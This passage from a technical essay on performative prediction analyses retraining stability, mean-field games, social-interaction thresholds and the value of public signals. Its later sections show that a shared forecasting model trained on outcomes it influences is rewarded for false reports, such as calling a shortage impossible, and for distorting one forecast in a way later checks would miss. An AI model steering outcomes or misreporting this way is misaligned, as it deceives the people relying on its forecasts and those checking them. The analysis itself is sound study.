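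This doesn't yet make retraining a contraction, because the distances can grow before they shrink. Suppose a national forecast moves the national price by 0.5 cents per cent. A village price moves by 0.5 cents for each cent in the village forecast and by 2 cents for each cent in the national one, but the village has no effect on the nation. The matrix is

| | Village forecast | National forecast |
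|---|---|---|
| Village price | 0.5 | 2 |
| National price | 0 | 0.5 |

and its spectral radius is only 0.5. If the village forecast starts out right and the national forecast starts one cent too high, the village forecast is off by 2 cents after one retraining, 2 after the second, 1.5 after the third and 1 after the fourth. An observer who stopped after two months would probably conclude that the system was unstable.

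Mahrous and Di Pietro deal with this by measuring each agent's distance in a different unit. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result on non-negative matrices, provides positive units q₁, …, qₙ for which each entry of Γq is at most α times the matching entry of q, with α below 1. They divide each agent's distance by its unit and take the largest result as the size of a change. In the example, we can use units of 8 cents for the village and 1 cent for the nation. The first row then gives 0.5 × 8 + 2 × 1 = 6, which is 0.75 × 8, and the second gives 0.5, which is less than 0.75 × 1. In these units, every retraining shrinks the gap by at least a quarter, so Banach's theorem applies.

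Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated a more extreme case with 100 agents and a spectral radius of 0.5. They arranged the influences so that a single retraining could enlarge some errors fivefold. The errors grew at first, then died away.

The same proof covers imperfect retraining. If each retrained model is within η of the best model, measured in the chosen units, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of the stable list. When every model has the same unit and α is 0.8, this bound is 5η, where 5 is the fuel market's amplification factor. Independent errors would usually leave the forecasts much closer to the stable list than the bound allows.

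### Two conditions, three matrices

We can compare the two conditions in three arrangements of models that each publish one number and minimise squared error. For such models, the number in Narang and colleagues' condition is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the feedback matrix. In all three arrangements, every price moves by c when all forecasts rise by one cent. In the first, all models forecast one price, so every entry is c/n. In the second, each village's price depends only on that village's forecast. In the third, the villages form a ring, and each price depends only on the next village's forecast.

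| Feedback matrix | Root of summed squares | Spectral radius | Both for n = 100 and c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common price | c | c | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Separate villages | c√n | c | 8 and 0.8 |
| Ring of villages | c√n | c | 8 and 0.8 |

Retraining converges in all three cases, and the largest error shrinks by at least a fifth each month. The spectral radius is enough to prove convergence in every case, but the root of the summed squares is enough only for the common price. Mahrous and Di Pietro use the ring for this comparison, and show that in this class of problems their condition is never the stricter of the two.

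The difference arises because the root of the summed squares allows for a change in the forecasts that has its full effect on every price at once. Such a change exists when all the models forecast one common price, because raising every forecast moves that price. When the villages are separate, a change to one village's forecast alone has its full effect on that village's price and no effect on the others.

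The spectral radius is the same in all three cases because every row sums to c. If all errors are equal, the matrix multiplies them by c, and it can't multiply the largest error in any list by more than c. So the threshold stays at c = 1 however the influence on each price is divided among the forecasts, even if villages depend partly on their own forecast and partly on their neighbours'. If the rows have different sums, the spectral radius lies between the smallest and largest sums.

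Both conditions ignore the direction of the influence, so both can fail in a stable market. In the market with 4,000 stove owners, a constant of 0.00012 per household gives an absolute sum of 1.2, so neither condition holds. But the signed total is 0.24, and retraining converges within a few months. Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that a spectral radius above 1 is not enough to diagnose instability.

### What goes wrong above the threshold

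Retraining can diverge above the threshold, but that leaves open whether a better learning method would succeed. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases with a spectral radius of 1 + ε in which every method does badly for a while. If we spread the influence evenly over the models, the matrix in these cases is the same as the fuel market's with a total influence of 1 + ε.

In these cases, the agents know everything about the market except whether a hidden shift of size Δ raises or lowers the base. Feedback magnifies this shift. At a total of 1.2, raising the base by one cent lowers the self-consistent forecast by five cents. The two possible stable lists lie at a distance of Δ/ε on either side of zero. An agent group whose models are closer to the wrong list has an excess loss of at least Δ²/2 in that round.

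Mahrous and Di Pietro then add noise with a variance of 8Δ²/ε to the observations. With this much noise, no method can reliably tell the two cases apart in the first 1/(2ε) rounds, so the expected excess loss keeps adding up over those rounds. Sharing data doesn't help, because the proof holds even for a learner that sees all the agents' observations.

The theorem covers only two rounds at a total of 1.2 and fifty at 1.01, so it is weaker than a claim that learning is impossible above the threshold. It doesn't rule out the agents working out the answer in later rounds. Without noise, a forecaster who knows that the slope is 1.2 needs only one month: if a forecast of 101 leads to a price of 101.2, the base must be −20 and the self-consistent forecast 100. Each of these cases also has exactly one stable list.

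Above the threshold, the difficulty of computing a self-consistent forecast depends on the number of different outcomes. Anagnostides and colleagues prove their hardness result for one model with many parameters, but in their examples each parameter has its own outcome and its own squared error. The same examples can therefore describe many models that each forecast a different price, with all the prices linked. They also show that, for general responses, any method may need a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

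None of this applies to a single common price, which involves only one equation. In the market with a total of 1.2, a forecast of 40 is too high and a forecast of 160 is too low. Each month, forecasters could publish the midpoint of the range, see whether the price comes out above or below it, and halve the range accordingly. After seven months, the range would be less than a cent wide. But all 10,000 models would have to publish the same trial forecast, which separate companies are unlikely to arrange.

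### Penalties and measurements

An agent can react less to the data by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference value. If the penalty is λᵢ/2 times the squared distance from the reference, Mahrous and Di Pietro's entries become aᵢⱼ/(μᵢ + λᵢ). For a loss of half the squared error, μ is 1, so a λ of 0.5 lowers a total of 1.2 to 0.8.

The penalty makes the result depend on the reference. In the market F(p) = −20 + 1.2p, the forecasts settle at 100 if the reference is 100, but someone has to know that value already to choose it. If the reference is 90, the forecasts settle at 83.3 and the price is 80, so the forecast is 3.3 cents too high and the price is twice as far from 100 as the reference is.

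One company can do little with such a penalty. If models with different penalties all forecast one price, the spectral radius is the sum of cᵢ/(1 + λᵢ). Setting λ to 0.5 in a single household's model lowers this sum by 0.00004. Setting it to 0.5 in half of the models lowers the sum to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is still not below the threshold.

Choosing a penalty also requires knowing the matrix. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that each entry describes how agent i's gradient would respond if agent j deployed a different model, which nobody observes directly. Changes in agent j's model and in agent i's data can also have a common cause. With 10,000 models forecasting different prices, the matrix would have 100 million entries to estimate.

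In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) estimate sensitivity from the retraining process. For each player, they divide the change in the gradient by the change in the deployed models and keep the largest ratio seen so far. They then adjust the losses until the curvature exceeds the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. In experiments with prediction platforms, crude-oil producers and ride-sharing companies, their method converged faster and reached lower losses than five other methods.

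The idea works especially well for one common price, because joint retraining gives the total directly, without measuring individual households. In the market with a total of 0.8, the forecast rises from 60 to 68 and the price from 68 to 74.4, so the ratio of the two increases is 6.4/8 = 0.8. But if crude oil adds a cent to the base in the second month, the same calculation gives 7.4/8 = 0.925, which is too high. The largest ratio seen so far can instead be too low if the forecasts haven't yet reached the range where people react most strongly. Zhong and colleagues keep the root of the summed squares, so for separate villages their method would add far more curvature than necessary.

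### Stability without a limit on influence

We can drop all these conditions if we ask for less than a single stable list of models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider learners with no regret, whose average loss in the long run is no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Suppose every company uses such a learner, and suppose we pick a past month at random and use all the models from that month together. On average over these random choices, no company could lower its loss by switching to one fixed model if the data stayed the same.

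The proof is short. No regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data each company actually saw. Each month's data are drawn fresh after the companies choose their models, so the differences between observed and expected losses average out to zero. The losses must be bounded, but the proof doesn't limit how strongly people react or how many companies there are, and the response doesn't have to be continuous.

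Retraining only on the latest data can have regret, but retraining on the entire history has none if the loss is strongly convex and its gradients are bounded. In the example without a self-consistent forecast, the outcome is 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster publishes the average of all past outcomes, the forecast approaches one half, and in hindsight no fixed forecast would have been much better. But the outcome is still 0 or 1 every month, so the forecast is always wrong by about one half.

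Using the whole history also slows divergence. With a total of 1.2, the gap to the self-consistent price grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2/t in month t, because the newest price is only one of t prices in the average. A gap of one cent grows to about 2.8 cents in ten years. When the models use only the latest price, the gap reaches that size in six months.

This kind of stability doesn't make the self-consistent forecast unique. In the market where 40, 100 and 160 are all self-consistent, the models could forecast 40 in a third of the months and 160 in the others. Every forecast would come true, and no company would have a reason to change anything. The same holds for any other mixture of the three forecasts.

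When influence is weak, such a mixture does lead back to a single model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, prove for a single forecaster that when εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture is stable. Their result covers εβ/γ = 1, which the contraction argument leaves out. Above 1, the average may not be stable. The mixture of 40 and 160 has an average of 120, but if everybody in that market saw a forecast of 120, the price would be 130.

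## What happens when each user is negligible but the population is large?

A shared forecast keeps its full influence as the population grows, even though each user's share of that influence shrinks toward zero. In a large enough fuel market, a single household has a negligible effect on the price, but a one-cent change in everybody's forecast still moves the price by 0.8 cents. Mathematicians call this the mean-field limit, in which the number of users grows without bound while their total influence stays fixed.

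### Taking the limit

Give each of n households the constant c/n, so that the price is

20 + (c/n)(p₁ + … + pₙ),

with c = 0.8, and let n grow. A one-cent rise in one household's forecast moves the price by c/n, which tends to zero. The same holds for any fixed number of households, since a hundred of them together move the price by 100c/n. But a fixed share of the population keeps its influence. One per cent of the households move the price by 0.01c whether they number a hundred or a million, and all of them together move it by c.

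The formula contains only the average forecast, so in the limit we can replace the list of forecasts with that one number and ignore which household saw which forecast. If the response is curved, we need to know what share of households sees each forecast, but we still don't need to know which households they are.

A large population reduces the effect of independent errors on the price, but not the effect of an error that all households share. Suppose household i sees the forecast p + u + eᵢ, where u is a common error with a standard deviation of 3 cents and eᵢ is the household's own error, independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 10 cents. The price is then F(p) + cu + (c/n)(e₁ + … + eₙ). The last term has a standard deviation of 10c/√n cents, because independent errors partly cancel. The term cu has a standard deviation of 3c cents for any n.

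| Households | Per-user constant | Total constant | Price error from own errors (cents) | Price error from the common error (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000008 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

For a single household, its own error matters more than three times as much as the common error. With 10,000 households, the common error matters thirty times as much as the households' own errors, even though it is the smaller part of every forecast.

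The assumption that each household's constant is c/n is reasonable if the dealers' stocks grow with the number of customers, so that one order takes a smaller share of the stock in a larger market. If new households moved to a town whose depot stayed the same size, each household would keep its constant of 0.00008, and the total would reach 1 at 12,500 households. If each constant shrank faster than 1/n, the total would approach zero as the market grew, and so would the forecast's influence.

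### Mean-field games

Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions coined the term "mean field games" for games with so many players that each one interacts only with the population as a whole. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity*, starts from a game with N players. Each player's situation changes with their own actions, random noise independent of everyone else's, and the distribution of all players' situations. Two assumptions make it possible to take the limit as N grows: all players have the same costs and follow the same rules, and they react only to the distribution, not to which player is in which situation.

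In the limit, we can study one representative player who faces a given distribution. In equilibrium, the player's strategy is the best one against that distribution, and the distribution is the one that results when everyone uses that strategy. As Laurière points out, this makes the equilibrium a fixed point. The distribution acts as a self-consistent forecast, since it comes true once everyone has reacted to it.

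The first condition treats the population as unaffected by any one agent. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) states that if one agent changes strategy and the rest don't, the population's path stays fixed. This turns a game among thousands into a planning problem for one agent. The second condition brings back the influence that the first leaves out, because it covers what happens when everyone adopts the same strategy. A common way to find an equilibrium is to alternate between the two, which amounts to retraining. According to Laurière, this alternation typically converges when the combined map is a contraction, but a contraction is hard to guarantee in many models.

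The population may affect the outcome only through a few numbers. Makkar and colleagues use a test routing game with 25 possible trips and 16 routes for each, so the full distribution covers 400 combinations. Travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 stretches of road, so 56 numbers are enough. In the fuel market with its linear response, one number is enough.

Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, credit Huang, Malhamé and Caines with the first general result on how well the limit describes a finite population in continuous-time games. If all n players use the strategy from the mean-field game, no player can expect to gain more than an amount of order 1/√n by switching to another one. Djete and Touzi strengthen this from an average guarantee to one that holds for all players at once, or for most of them under weaker assumptions. These guarantees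 cover only one player switching while the others keep their strategies, so they don't limit what happens when a new forecast makes all the players switch together.

In the basic model, all the noise is independent, so it averages out, and the population follows a predictable path even though its members don't. Common noise is randomness that reaches everybody at once. It doesn't average out, so the population's path remains random in the limit, and the players' best strategies depend on how the common noise turns out. In the fuel market, u is common noise. With infinitely many households, the only uncertainty left in the price is the 2.4 cents that comes from not knowing u. Each household can still regard the price as outside its control. Laurière refers to proofs that the mean-field game approximates the finite one with and without common noise.

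### Three outcomes from the same small influences

Much can depend on people's total influence even when each person's is negligible, as a classic economic model shows. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) study people who choose between two options and care about what others choose. Each person acts on their expectation of the average choice, and we can let a forecaster publish that expectation.

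Suppose each household either orders oil this month (+1) or waits (−1), and the forecaster publishes m, a forecast of the average choice. An m of 0 means an even split, and an m of 0.5 means that 75 per cent will order. A household that expects many orders fears the depot will run out, so a higher m makes it more likely to order. It orders if Jm is greater than its private reluctance, where J measures how much households care about what the others do. Reluctance varies between households and is negative for those who would rather order anyway. Brock and Durlauf assume it follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution, in which the share of households with a reluctance below z is 1/(1 + e^(−2βz)). A large β means that reluctance varies little between households.

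The share that orders is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2βJm)). The average choice is twice this share minus 1, which simplifies to

tanh(bm), with b = βJ.

A forecast is self-consistent if m = tanh(bm), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. In physics, this is the Curie–Weiss equation for a magnet in which every atom tends to point in the average direction of all the others, and b falls as the magnet gets hotter.

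The slope of the response is b(1 − tanh²(bm)). It is largest at m = 0, where it equals b, so b is the total influence constant. If b is below 1, the map is a contraction and an even split is the only self-consistent forecast. This is also true of the even split at b = 1, because tanh(m) is smaller than m for every positive m. Retraining still converges to it, but very slowly. A forecast that starts at 0.5 is still at about 0.12 after a hundred retrainings.

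When b is above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the diagonal, so a small positive forecast produces a larger average choice. Since the average can't exceed 1 and the curve keeps flattening, it crosses the diagonal exactly once more on the positive side. The same happens on the negative side. At b = 1.5, the self-consistent forecasts are 0, 0.859 and −0.859. The even split at 0 is unstable because the slope there is 1.5, and the other two are stable because the slope at each is 0.39. At the stable forecasts, either about 93 per cent of the households order this month or about 7 per cent do, and their private reasons are the same in both cases.

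With 10,000 households, a change of one unit in one household's forecast moves the expected average choice by at most b/10,000. That is 0.00008 at b = 0.8, where the outcome is unique, and 0.00015 at b = 1.5, where it is not. Both effects are too small to notice in data on one household. Data on the whole population can also mislead if they all come from near a stable outcome. Near the stable outcome of 0.859 at b = 1.5, feedback amplifies a small shock by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.39), or about 1.6, compared with 5 in the fuel market with a total of 0.8. The feedback therefore looks weaker than in the fuel market, which has only one self-consistent price.

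The individual differences that average out in the limit can decide which outcome occurs. If the forecaster publishes 0 at b = 1.5, the average choice of 10,000 households will typically differ from zero by about 0.01, or 50 orders away from an even split. Each retraining at first multiplies this gap by nearly 1.5, and the forecast moves from 0.01 to 0.8 in thirteen retrainings. A population of a million would typically start only 0.001 from zero, which delays this growth by about six retrainings but doesn't prevent it.

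A gradual change in private reasons can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose every household slowly becomes more inclined to order, so that the response is tanh(1.5m + k), with k rising from zero. If most households are waiting at first, the average choice rises slowly from −0.859 to about −0.58. When k passes about 0.21, the lower self-consistent forecast disappears, and retraining moves the market to the upper one, near 0.92. The share of households that order jumps from 21 to 96 per cent. Without feedback, a k of 0.21 would only turn an even split into 60 to 40. Brock and Durlauf use the model to explain threshold effects like this one and large differences in behaviour between otherwise similar groups.

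*Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* points out that the pattern does not depend on the logistic distribution. For any symmetric distribution, the slope at an even split is 2J times the density of households whose reluctance is close to zero. The total constant in a yes-or-no decision therefore depends on how many people are nearly indifferent, and depends little on those who have already made up their minds.

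If the households prefer to avoid the crowd, the response is tanh(−1.5m), and zero is the only self-consistent forecast. With retraining, the forecasts end up alternating between 0.859 and −0.859 instead of converging to zero. When the forecast is that most households will order, most of them wait, and vice versa.

### Dobrushin's condition

In 1968 Roland Dobrushin proved a theorem about populations whose members react directly to one another. Each member has a random state, such as ordering or waiting, with probabilities that depend on the other members' states. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that changing only member j's state can change the probability of any event about member i's state. If the total influence on each member, cᵢ₁ + cᵢ₂ + …, is never more than some number c below 1, then only one joint distribution of all the states is compatible with these reactions, even if the population is infinite.

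The proof has the same outline as the one for a single forecast. Suppose two joint distributions were both compatible, and let d be the largest amount by which they differ on any one member. Each member i reacts to the others, and the distributions differ on each of those by at most d. They can therefore differ on member i by at most (cᵢ₁ + cᵢ₂ + …)d, which is at most cd. For the member on which they differ most, this gives d ≤ cd, so d must be zero. The argument then extends to groups of members.

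The households in the Curie–Weiss model fit this description if they watch each other's orders instead of a forecast. When one household switches from waiting to ordering, the average choice rises by 2/n, and another household's probability of ordering rises by at most b/n. These bounds add up to almost b over all the other households. For a large population, Dobrushin's condition is therefore b < 1, the threshold we found before.

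The theorem guarantees a unique collective state if the influences sum to less than 1, however large the largest one is. If each household watches only four neighbours, each with an influence of 0.2, the sum is 0.8 and the collective state is unique. If each of 10,000 households has an influence of 0.00015 on every other, the sum is 1.5 and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though each influence is more than a thousand times smaller.

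Dobrushin's condition, like the others of this kind, is sufficient but not necessary. On an infinite square grid where each person imitates four neighbours, it stops applying when the four influences add up to 1. The real threshold is a sum of √2, or about 1.41, which follows from the exact solution Lars Onsager found in 1944 for the corresponding model of a magnet. A person's four neighbours also influence each other indirectly, but far less than if everybody watched everybody.

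In a finite population where everyone has some chance of making either choice, there is only one joint distribution, even above the threshold. At b = 1.5, that distribution has two peaks, one with most households ordering and one with most waiting. The expected time to move from one peak to the other grows exponentially with the number of households, and with 10,000 households it exceeds a human lifetime.

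### When can we ignore small players?

Several well-known theorems show that small players don't matter, but they concern different questions, so they don't contradict this. Only some of them depend on independence.

Kearns and Mansour bound how much a player can lose by ignoring their own effect on the collective result. Let τ be the largest influence that any player has on the summary of everyone's actions, and ρ the largest slope of the payoffs as that summary changes. A player who treats the summary as given can lose at most about τρ. In a vote among 10,000 people, with payoffs that rise by at most one unit as the yes share goes from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.0001. The bound holds for every combination of the other players' actions, so it applies whether they act independently or all follow the same forecast. A household can therefore justify taking the price as given, but the forecaster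 can't justify this by the same bound, because its influence is the sum of the users' influences.

The second kind of theorem limits how many players can have a noticeable effect. *The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) defines a player's effect as the difference in the expected outcome when that player's signal is 1 rather than 0. The signal could be a vote, or a forecast of "order" or "wait". If the signals are independent fair coin tosses and the outcome lies between −1 and 1, fewer than 4/α² players have an effect above α. For α = 0.1, that is fewer than 400 players, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

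For the proof, suppose k players each have an effect above α, and each one's signal is written as +1 or −1, where +1 goes with a higher outcome. For each of these players, the average of signal times outcome is more than α/2, so the average of the outcome times the sum of all k signals is more than kα/2. But independent signals mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √k. Since the outcome is never larger than 1, the average of the outcome times this sum can't exceed √k. Therefore kα/2 < √k, which gives k < 4/α².

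Gradwohl and colleagues credit Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky with the earlier result, which required the signals to be fully independent, or independent given some outside information. Their theorem requires only that each pair of players' signals be independent, because that is enough for the signals to cancel. It also covers signals with more than two values. Fewer than 8/(pα²) players have a chance above p of receiving a signal that shifts the expected outcome by more than α.

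When players share a signal, the cancellation no longer occurs and the theorem no longer applies. Gradwohl and colleagues give an extreme example in which everybody votes alike, so each vote reveals the whole result and all n players have the largest possible effect. In the fuel market, if the shared forecast is one cent higher, the price will be 0.8 cents higher because every household receives that forecast. Each household causes only 0.00008 cents of the rise. An effect here measures how strongly a player's signal is associated with the outcome, and a shared model creates that association for everyone.

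The exception for outside information lets us apply the theorem again, because the households' own errors are independent once we know the common error u. But the theorem then bounds only the effect of those own errors for a given u, and leaves out the 2.4 cents from the common error.

Even when users act independently and each has a small effect, the group can have a lot of control. Let 10,000 people each toss a fair coin, and let the outcome be 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. No single coin changes the expected outcome, so every effect is exactly zero, yet the coins together completely determine the outcome. The per-user constant reflects this control, because turning over any one coin always changes the outcome by 1. Gradwohl and colleagues construct an example in which votes are pairwise independent and more votes for an option never hurt it, but all effects are still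 zero.

Azrieli and Shmaya give a worst-case argument that works only if the players' influence constants shrink faster than 1/n. They also show that if the players choose at random and independently, each player's payoff will probably be close to its expected value even when the constants are considerably larger. In a game with 10,000 players and two options each, the worst-case argument guarantees a combination of choices in which nobody could gain more than 0.1 by switching only if each constant is at most 0.000005. The independence argument allows constants of about 0.00011, more than twenty times as large. If the players all based their choices on the same coin toss, their payoffs would no longer concentrate around the expected values in this way.

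### The weight of a public signal

These theorems take the players' reactions as given. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show for an infinite population that people who want to act like everyone else rely more on a shared forecast than its accuracy justifies, because others see it too.

Each person wants to choose an action close to an unknown quantity θ and also close to what others do. In the fuel market, θ could be the base price. It doesn't react to the forecast in this model; only people's actions do. If r is the weight on matching the others, the best choice is

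action = (1 − r) × own estimate of θ + r × expected average action.

Everybody sees the public signal y, which is θ plus an error. Each person also has a private signal, such as a hint from the local dealer, with an independent error. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of each private one. Someone who cared only about θ would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β).

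To find the equilibrium, assume that everybody puts a weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on the private one. Private errors average out, so the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ. Nobody knows θ, so each person replaces it with the best estimate, in which the private signal has the weight β/(α + β). Putting this into the rule above gives an action in which the weight on the private signal is

[(1 − r) + r(1 − w)] × β/(α + β).

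In equilibrium this must equal 1 − w, and solving for w gives

w = α / (α + β(1 − r)).

With α = β = 1 and r = 0.5, the weight on the public signal is 1/1.5, or 0.67, instead of the 0.5 it would be at r = 0. If the signal's error has a standard deviation of 10 cents, the average action typically misses θ by 6.7 cents instead of 5. At r = 0.9, the weight is 0.91. The forecast is no more accurate, and everyone is still acting rationally. People rely more on the public signal when they guess what others believe because they know that everyone has seen it. The private signal has a weight of one half in a person's own estimate of θ, one quarter in their guess of the average estimate, and one eighth in their guess of what others guess on average.

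The opposite happens when people want to differ from one another. If each person's best action is their estimate of θ minus half the average action they expect, the public signal gets only 40 per cent of the total weight on the two signals.

Morris and Shin conclude that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off. They measure welfare by how close individual actions are to θ. The mean squared distance is

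(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²,

and it rises with α whenever α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. Many readers took this as an argument against openness by central banks.

Svensson (2006) accepts the model but disputes that reading in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original paper. The condition can hold only if r is above one half, so in the example with r = 0.5, a better public signal always helps. Also, (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than 1/8, so making the public signal more precise does harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as what each person knows privately. Svensson considers this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data and analysis than any private forecaster. At r = 0.75, the most unfavourable case, and with β = 1, the mean squared distance is 1 without a public signal and 1.33 with one that has an eighth of the private precision.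 It returns to 1 when the public signal has half the private precision, and falls to 0.68 when the two are equally precise.

In a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions for independent errors and then consider correlated ones. In their example, private signals share a common mistake, as they would if a false conventional wisdom had taken hold. The central bank has two sources, one of which is affected by the same mistake. If the mistake affects that source twice as strongly as it affects the private signals, the bank's best estimate from both sources has half the error variance of the clean source alone. But publishing the combined estimate leaves people with a mean squared distance of 0.39, compared with 0.35 if the bank publishes only the clean source, because the combined estimate repeats a mistake that people are already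 making. This result depends on how strongly the mistake affects the bank's source. If it is only as strong there as in the private signals, publishing the combined estimate is better, with a distance of 0.2.

In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2011) extend the model so that central banks can act on what they know as well as announce it. In this version, they find disclosure undesirable for all parameter values.

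Svensson uses the same formula for w, and the dispute is about what counts as a good result. For a market price, the usual measure is not the obvious one, because the fuel price depends on the average action, and private errors cancel in the average. Morris and Shin calculate that, for n people and an observer who cares only about the average, the best weight on the public signal is α/(α + nβ). With equal precisions and 10,000 households, that is 0.0001, while the households choose 0.67. As n grows without bound, the average of the private signals becomes exactly right, and adding any imperfect public signal makes it worse. Morris and Shin call the example simplistic because it requires independent private errors, and they expect real private signals to draw partly on the same information.

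## Does training respond to one user's share of the influence or to the whole?

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes responds to neither, because it treats each outcome as fixed. Training responds to influence only when it compares forecasts by the outcomes they produce. It then responds to one user's share if it varies a single answer and scores only that answer, and to the whole if it varies a model that serves every user.

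Suppose the households in the fuel market see a probability instead of a price: the chance that the dealers run out of oil next month. A higher forecast makes them buy early, and early buying makes a shortage more likely. If household i sees the forecast pᵢ, the probability of a shortage is

q = a + c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ.

The Brier score measures how wrong a forecast was by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 if there isn't. Household i's forecast has an expected loss of q(1 − pᵢ)² + (1 − q)pᵢ², which simplifies to

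pᵢ² + q(1 − 2pᵢ).

### Where influence enters the gradient

Gradient-based training moves a forecast in the direction that lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss has a direct part, 2(pᵢ − q), from the forecast itself, and an indirect part, (1 − 2pᵢ) times the rate of change of q. The indirect part depends on the set-up.

| What training does | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|
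| Treats outcomes as fixed data | 2(p − q) |
| Optimises one answer and holds all others fixed | 2(pᵢ − q) + cᵢ(1 − 2pᵢ) |
| Optimises shared parameters on the outcomes they produce | 2(p − q) + (c₁ + … + cₙ)(1 − 2p) |

Gradient descent on observed outcomes treats those outcomes as fixed data. As Oesterheld and colleagues explain, each outcome enters the calculation as a recorded 0 or 1, which has no derivative with respect to the forecast. The gradient is therefore zero only at p = q, so training can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. The total constant still determines whether retraining converges, but the gradient does not reward changing the outcome.

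The last row uses the sum of all the constants because a shared model publishes one number, so it can't change one household's forecast without changing the rest.

The per-user constant appears alone only if training also scores each forecast alone. If a procedure varies one household's forecast but scores the change by the summed losses of all n households, the resulting change in q affects all n losses, and the indirect part becomes cᵢ times the sum of all the terms 1 − 2pⱼ. When the households have equal constants and see equal forecasts, this equals ncᵢ(1 − 2p), which contains the total constant ncᵢ even though only one forecast varied.

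### A forecast of zero

To compare different strengths of influence, we can adjust the base a so that the self-consistent forecast is always 0.25. If c is the influence that training counts, this means a = 0.25(1 − c). Setting the derivative to zero gives a best report of

0.25 − 0.25c/(1 − 2c)

for c up to one third. Beyond that, the best report is 0.

| Influence counted | Best report | Probability of a shortage | Expected loss |
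|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.00006 (one household) | 0.249985 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.1833 |
| 0.6 (10,000 households) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Optimising one household's answer changes it by only 0.000015, too little for anyone to notice. Optimising the shared forecast in the same market leads the model to report that a shortage is impossible, when one would occur in one month out of ten. This false forecast has nearly half the expected loss of the honest forecast of 0.25, which would be 0.1875.

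The best report reaches zero when the total influence is one third, well below the threshold of 1 at which retraining stops converging. A market can therefore be stable under retraining and still offer a large reward for a false forecast.

### Why the pull is toward predictable events

We can split the expected loss into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the error in the forecast, and the second is the uncertainty of the event. Without influence, a forecaster can reduce only the error, but with influence it can also reduce the uncertainty by moving q toward 0 or 1. Near a self-consistent forecast, doing this adds little error, because a small deviation d adds only d² to the error term but changes the uncertainty in proportion to d.

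In the example, the pull happens to make shortages rarer. If the self-consistent forecast were 0.75 with the same total of 0.6, the best report would be 1, shortages would happen 90 per cent of the time, and the loss would again be 0.1. The score rewards predictability, whether the predictable outcome is a full tank or an empty one.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out this trade-off for yes-or-no outcomes that respond linearly to the forecast. Their formula gives the same 0.167 for an influence of 0.2. It puts the best report at one of the two extremes whenever the influence is one half or more, except when the influence is exactly one half and the event would otherwise be a coin toss. They compare this with a naive forecaster who repeats the last observed frequency. If the market starts at its self-consistent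 forecast and the influence is positive, the naive forecaster makes no systematic error and doesn't shift the outcome. In that case, accounting for the influence lowers the loss but introduces a systematic error and shifts the outcome.

When people react against the forecast, the pull on the report reverses. With an influence of −0.2, the best report is 0.286 instead of 0.25. Households then do less panic buying, and the probability of a shortage falls to 0.243. The event becomes more predictable even though the report moves toward one half.

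The incentive also depends on when the forecast is scored. Tsoy and colleagues consider a provider that replaces its forecasts so often that each is scored before people react to it. If only the loss on a single forecast counts, the provider does best by reporting honestly. If the next period's loss also counts, it does better by distorting the first forecast to make the second one easier. With an influence of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9 on the second period, a provider in a market that starts at 0.25 would publish 0.203 first. That lowers the next probability to 0.241, which the provider then reports correctly, so checking only the last forecast would not reveal the distortion.

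### How much can steering gain?

A forecaster with little influence has little to gain from using it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes learning, which fits a model to existing data, from steering, which also moves the data. Let P be the forecaster's power, defined as the largest average change in people's data that it can cause by deploying a different model. Let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. Then steering can lower the forecaster's loss by at most 4LP compared with training on past data.

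The proof compares the best steering model and the ordinarily trained model on the old training data. Each model the firm could deploy produces data within P of the current data, so any two of them produce data within 2P of each other. Judging either model on the old training data instead of the data it produces changes its loss by at most 2LP. The ordinary model does at least as well on the old data, because its training minimised loss on that data. When each model is judged on the data it produces, the ordinary model's loss can therefore exceed the steering model's by at most 4LP.

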